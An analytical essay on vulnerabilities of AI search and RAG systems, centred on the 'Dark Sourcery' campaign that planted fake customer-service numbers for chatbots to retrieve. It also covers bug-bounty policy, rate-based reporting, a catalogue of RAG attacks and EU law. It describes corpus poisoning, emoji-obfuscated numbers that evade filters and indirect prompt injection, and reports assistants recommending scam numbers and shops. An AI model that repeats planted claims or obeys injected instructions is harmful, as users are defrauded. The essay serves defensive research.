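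Robust-IR, which is on their list, comes closest to contradicting them. It covered poisoning, adversarial documents, errors in RAG systems and some effects on users. Its proposal mentions language models as evaluation tools, but not their preference for their own text, and it doesn't cover changes in how people think. It also dealt with search and recommendation in general, so generative systems were one topic among many. A year earlier, the Robust-IR organisers had also claimed a gap, writing that the field lacked dedicated workshops. The organisers cite the AIRWeb taxonomy but leave AIRWeb out of their list of related workshops.

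VulGen also overlaps with security workshops. Its list includes LLMSEC at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lock-LLM at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and AISec and HAIPS at CCS. AISec has published work on AI and security for many years. Greshake and colleagues presented their 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection there, and one of the systems they attacked was Bing's chatbot, an early generative search engine. Attacks on generative search were therefore an established topic at AISec, although the workshop covers AI security as a whole.

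The organisers' claim holds if it means that no workshop in their survey focused mainly on this exact combination of subjects, but people had already been meeting to discuss the individual subjects. AIRWeb took place before the survey period and INFUSE after it. INFUSE, which was meant to draw attention to harms from search services that use language models, met almost four months before VulGen's date. The VulGen organisers could hardly have included it, since Sun announced in February that SIGIR had accepted their proposal.

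### No public record of the outcome

All available information about VulGen comes from plans and announcements made before the event. The VulGen'26 website gave 25 May as the date for notifying authors, but a copy of the site from that day lists no accepted abstracts. As of early October 2026, no list of abstracts, account of the group discussions or recording of the panel appears to be public, so it is unknown how many security researchers came, which case studies the groups wrote, or whether they agreed on what counts as a vulnerability.

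The organisers promised to summarise the findings in *SIGIR Forum*, the newsletter of the group that runs the conference, if participants consented. The newsletter comes out in June and December. The report on INFUSE appeared in the June issue, about two months after that workshop, so the earliest regular issue that could include a report on VulGen is December's.

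## The case for joint work by retrieval and security researchers

VulGen has published no results so far, so the case for joint work has to be judged on its reasoning. Sun and colleagues invite security researchers to take part but don't set out a step-by-step argument for it. One can be built from three premises:

1. A planted document does harm only if the system retrieves it and ranks it highly, and retrieval researchers know how to measure both.
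2. Security researchers write threat models, test defences against attackers who adapt, and have rules for reporting flaws.
3. The same weakness can cause both an accident and an attack, so a group that studies only one of them misses part of the problem.

A fraud that made the news in September 2026 is a good test of all three.

### False phone numbers for 374 brands

The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports that three security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, found automated campaigns that plant false customer service numbers where chatbots and search engines will pick them up. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews how to change a flight may get the number of a fake call centre. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), the person who answers offers to make the change, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline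 would. The researchers call the campaign Dark Sourcery. They rang some of the numbers and heard this routine, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*.

This is corpus poisoning on the open web. The scammers publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages rather than attacking the models. Globes reports thousands of new posts a day, some on government and university sites. The phone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters that get past filters, but a language model still parses them as numbers. Even after a site deletes a post, an archived copy can still supply the number.

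IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the figure of 374 comes from the researchers' own company, Vigilance Security, and isn't an independent count. As the press describes it, the figure covers brands that scammers targeted, not brands whose false number an assistant gave out. Nobody knows how many people have lost money.

The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that Marcia Hannon rang a number that Google displayed while she was trying to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six elderly travellers. She signed a form, and the scammer billed her card $4,500. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious.

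The trick is older than the September report. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted false numbers in ordinary Google results for years. In August 2025, the OECD's incident monitor logged cases involving Google's and OpenAI's systems (OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025)). That December, the security company Aurascape described a campaign against airlines that it believed was the first of its kind in the real world, but the OECD's earlier entry makes that doubtful.

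### How many of the false numbers get through

The number of targeted brands is weak evidence of how often an assistant repeats a false number. As with any planted document, the system must retrieve the page and the model must then repeat its claim. Better ranking or spam filtering would help prevent the retrieval, and a more careful generator would help prevent the repetition. Testing the generator alone can give a misleading estimate of the danger, as Yin and colleagues found with their fixed injected instruction. Retrieval researchers have spent decades developing methods for choosing test questions, judging results and comparing systems, all of which apply here.

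Ranking tests matter less when an attacker extracts private documents by asking questions, because the attacker has no planted page to get ranked. Retrieval researchers are also used to collections they can inspect. With ChatGPT, they can count the false numbers in its answers but can't see which candidate pages its retriever rejected.

### What a threat model adds

The scammers want people to call them, and they don't need to know anything about the model. The less skilled ones post a phone number beside a company's name on several obscure sites, as Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes. More capable ones break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and upload PDFs that the sites' administrators don't notice.

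Writing this down changes which defences look promising. Weighting sources by reputation should work well against obscure sites, but a hijacked university page would inherit the university's high weight. Tests that planted pages only on unknown blogs would miss this problem, and tests that used only ordinary phone numbers would miss the emojis, which look like an adaptation to filters.

Retrieval researchers already have some of these habits. For example, work on competitive search models publishers who react to a ranking. Security researchers, meanwhile, don't always match their reputation. Nouyep and colleagues found that many proposed defences for RAG systems appear at the end of attack papers without being systematically tested, and that attackers have already bypassed several of them.

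The two fields differ more clearly in their rules for reporting flaws. Security researchers normally tell the product's owner privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Retrieval research has no established equivalent. However, the security procedure went badly in the phone-number case.

### Why Google and OpenAI closed the reports

According to the researchers' account in Globes, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its reward programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary between queries. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, since nobody had breached their systems.

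Google's answer is consistent with its published policy. When it announced a reward programme for AI flaws, it excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, saying that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (SecurityWeek), though it still encouraged researchers to report them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports rewards of up to $30,000. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded payment for issues the company already knew about, and by September 2026 it had known about scam numbers for some time.

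There are good reasons for this policy. A reward programme works best when one report leads to one repair. If scammers publish thousands of posts a day, removing the reported one achieves little, and a bounty on scam numbers might tempt people to plant them. Google treats the matter as spam. ITZine's *Google вывел мошеннические номера в результатах поиска* quotes Google's press office as saying that the company's anti-spam systems effectively keep scams out of AI Overviews. "Out of scope" may therefore mean only that a different team is responsible. The drawback for researchers is that a spam complaint may get neither the named handler nor the decision that a security report usually gets.

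OpenAI runs a second programme for safety problems that "fall outside conventional security vulnerabilities". The closest category on OpenAI's list covers text that hijacks someone's agent, making it take a harmful action or leak private information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, and researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A false phone number in an ordinary answer doesn't clearly fit this category. OpenAI's stated reason for closing the report is also practical, since an engineer who can't reproduce a fault will struggle to find its cause or confirm a repair.

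Even so, 50% is a high threshold. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent leak data one time in five. That would fall well short, but an attacker who sent five such emails would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

if the attempts were independent.

### Reporting a rate instead of a bug

Procedures for reporting software bugs rely on the same input producing the same fault. AI search answers vary from run to run, and in this case the planted posts also appear and disappear. A bad answer may therefore be impossible to reproduce even though the system keeps giving similar ones to other people.

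The table shows how easily a reviewer could miss the problem, assuming independent runs.

| Share of answers with a false number | Chance that five tries show none | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 4% | 82% | 74 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If a system gave a scammer's number in 4% of its answers to a question, a reviewer who asked the question five times would probably see nothing wrong. If 100,000 people asked it, about 4,000 would get the scammer's number.

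A report suited to such a system would state a rate and give enough detail for the company to check it:

- the exact questions, with several wordings of each, about brands chosen before the test began;
- the product, model version, language, country and dates;
- the number of runs and the number of false answers, with a margin of error;
- the same figures for comparable brands that scammers haven't targeted;
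- a saved copy of each answer and its cited pages, with the company's official contact details as proof that the number is false.

If 12 of 200 runs gave a scam number, the estimated rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%. If 200 runs after a repair produced none, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate had fallen below 1.5%. These calculations assume independent runs. If a single planted page caused all 12 false answers, the true uncertainty would be much larger, so researchers should spread the runs over many brands and days and report the results for each brand.

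One study of shopping advice, by the company Podqi, comes fairly close to this. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Podqi's tests, which used questions about some 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss an 8% rate on the grounds that a single answer didn't recur. All three rates would still fall far below the 50% that OpenAI's safety programme requires for hijacked agents.

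### When an accident and an attack share a weakness

Assistants also give out wrong phone numbers when nobody has planted false ones. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports that Gemini gave people a private individual's number as customer service for PayBox, a company that has no WhatsApp support line. The article attributes the problem to text that models memorise in training. Retrieved pages may be the more common source. In tests by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reported in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the number an assistant gave matched the company's customer service page in only 64% of cases, but it matched a page the assistant had cited in 93%. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because many companies have several numbers.

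An out-of-date directory and a scammer's PDF can therefore cause wrong answers for the same reason: the system accepts a company's phone number from a page the company doesn't control. Working separately, a retrieval team worried about old directories might choose the number that appears on the most pages, which scammers could exploit by publishing thousands of posts. A security team might block known scam numbers, but this wouldn't remove outdated ones. Accepting numbers only from a company's official website would prevent most errors of both kinds.

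That is good evidence for joint work on this weakness, but it doesn't extend to everything on VulGen's list. EchoLeak required an attacker, while the shallow learning that Melumad and Yun measured did not, and neither problem has an obvious counterpart for the other group of researchers to study.

### A catalogue that links RAG threats to software weaknesses

Security engineers already share a vocabulary for weaknesses in ordinary software, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It gives each type of weakness a number that scanning tools and reports can cite. In October 2026, Nouyep and colleagues at Université Clermont Auvergne published a "meta-model" that connects attacks on RAG systems to CWE numbers. They drew on 43 publications, of which 31 were mainly about attacks and 9 mainly about defences.

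Each entry in their catalogue links a surface that a RAG system exposes to the attack it enables, the weakness the attack exploits and the resulting risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. For corpus poisoning, the surface is document intake, the weakness is CWE-345 (insufficient verification of data authenticity) and the risk is to integrity. The catalogue lists 11 countermeasures for that risk. It contains 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 countermeasures, and fully covers seven of the ten risks on OWASP's list.

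An operator can filter the catalogue by six properties of a system. An internet provider's help assistant, for example, might handle only text, search internal files, face the public, run on a cloud model, keep no memory and take no actions. For this assistant, the published rules remove six of the 41 risks: one that needs a knowledge graph, four that need images or other media, and one that needs memory. Of the remaining 35, the rules mark four poisoning risks as less likely, because the documents are internal, and three confidentiality risks as more serious, because an outside company runs the model.

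If the assistant is set to search the open web, the same 35 risks remain, and only the four poisoning risks change, losing their "less likely" label. The assessment changes little even though the assistant now reads text from anyone with a website. The catalogue records whether an attack is possible, which one publication describing it is enough to establish, but not how often the attack still works after ranking. Retrieval researchers could supply those rates.

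CWE numbers are also of little use to an engineer for telling poisoning attacks apart. Poisoning accounts for 16 of the 38 attacks, and 14 of those map only to CWE-345. Nouyep and colleagues attribute this to the CWE's thin coverage of machine learning. Five risks have no listed countermeasure, among them contradictions between retrieved passages. That gap may come from the choice of papers, since TrustRAG and RAGShield both compare sources in some way.

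One person did all the coding for the catalogue, and nobody has yet tried it on a working product. It treats attacks one at a time, so it can't represent a chain like EchoLeak's, in which an injected instruction led to a data leak. It also leaves out studies of RAG quality that don't address security, so it won't help much with accidental failures.

### Leckie's test range

Researchers who want realistic results face a choice between posting false content publicly and limiting what they test. The Fudan team published false articles on real websites, while Zhang and colleagues declined to post false content and so could not attack commercial agents. A closed test range would avoid this choice, because researchers could plant documents in it without misleading anyone.

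The range that Leckie's group is building for generative AI might serve this purpose, although his VulGen'26 abstract doesn't mention a search index. If the range had one, retrieval researchers could contribute a realistic collection and ranking system, and security researchers could attack them. The range still wouldn't reproduce the private ranking systems of Google or OpenAI, so researchers would need to check its results against the real products.

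### Objections to joint work

A definition of "vulnerability" that runs from backdoors to intellectual laziness may be too broad to help researchers choose a problem or companies decide which reports to accept. But retrieval and security researchers may not need a shared definition. They could work together wherever one repair might prevent both an accident and an attack, or wherever a test has to cover both ranking and a hostile author. Their joint work would include false phone numbers and conflicting pages, but would leave lasting changes in how people think to researchers of user behaviour. The objection still counts against the widest version of VulGen's programme.

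Another objection is that the fields already mix. SIGIR 2025, a retrieval conference, accepted PR-Attack, which combines planted text with a manipulated prompt, and Sun and colleagues cite it themselves. But the mixing looks patchy. The eight major conferences that Nouyep and colleagues name as sources for their catalogue include two security venues but not SIGIR, though their keyword search may have missed relevant papers. A paper can also cross into another field's subject without using its methods, as when an attack on a search system skips the reranker. If the fields aren't using each other's methods, a shared end-to-end benchmark might achieve more than another workshop.

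Publishing attacks can help attackers when it reveals practical details, such as which websites AI search tools cite most readily, because those save a scammer time and money. Publishing the basic method helps them less, because the phone scammers were using it long before the September report. Researchers can publish success rates and defences but withhold target lists, and they can warn companies before publishing. A warning achieves little, however, if the company has no team that will accept it.

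The hardest objection to answer is that the companies hold the data, and retrieval and security researchers would still lack access to it if they worked together. They can measure rates from the systems' answers, as Podqi did, but only Google knows how often AI Overviews displayed a number that later proved false.

### Duties under European law

Sun and colleagues mention the EU's AI Act as a law that addresses the vulnerabilities of generative systems. Its duties cover AI search only in part. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to withstand manipulated data and inputs, but the list of high-risk uses doesn't include general web search. Article 55 requires companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Those duties apply to the model, whereas a scam phone number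 usually enters an AI answer through search results. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't help someone decide whether a phone number is real.

The Digital Services Act fits the phone-number case better. Articles 34 and 35 apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search. Their providers must assess the serious risks their services create, including those to consumer protection and from deliberate manipulation, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", which seems to cover a written answer. It is less clear how the definition applies to a chatbot that searches the web for only some questions.

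These are duties to manage risk across a whole service, so a single false number wouldn't by itself put a company in breach. Article 40 may matter more to researchers because it lets them, once approved, request data from these large services to study such risks. A joint team could use it to ask how often AI Overviews gave out numbers that Google later identified as fraudulent.
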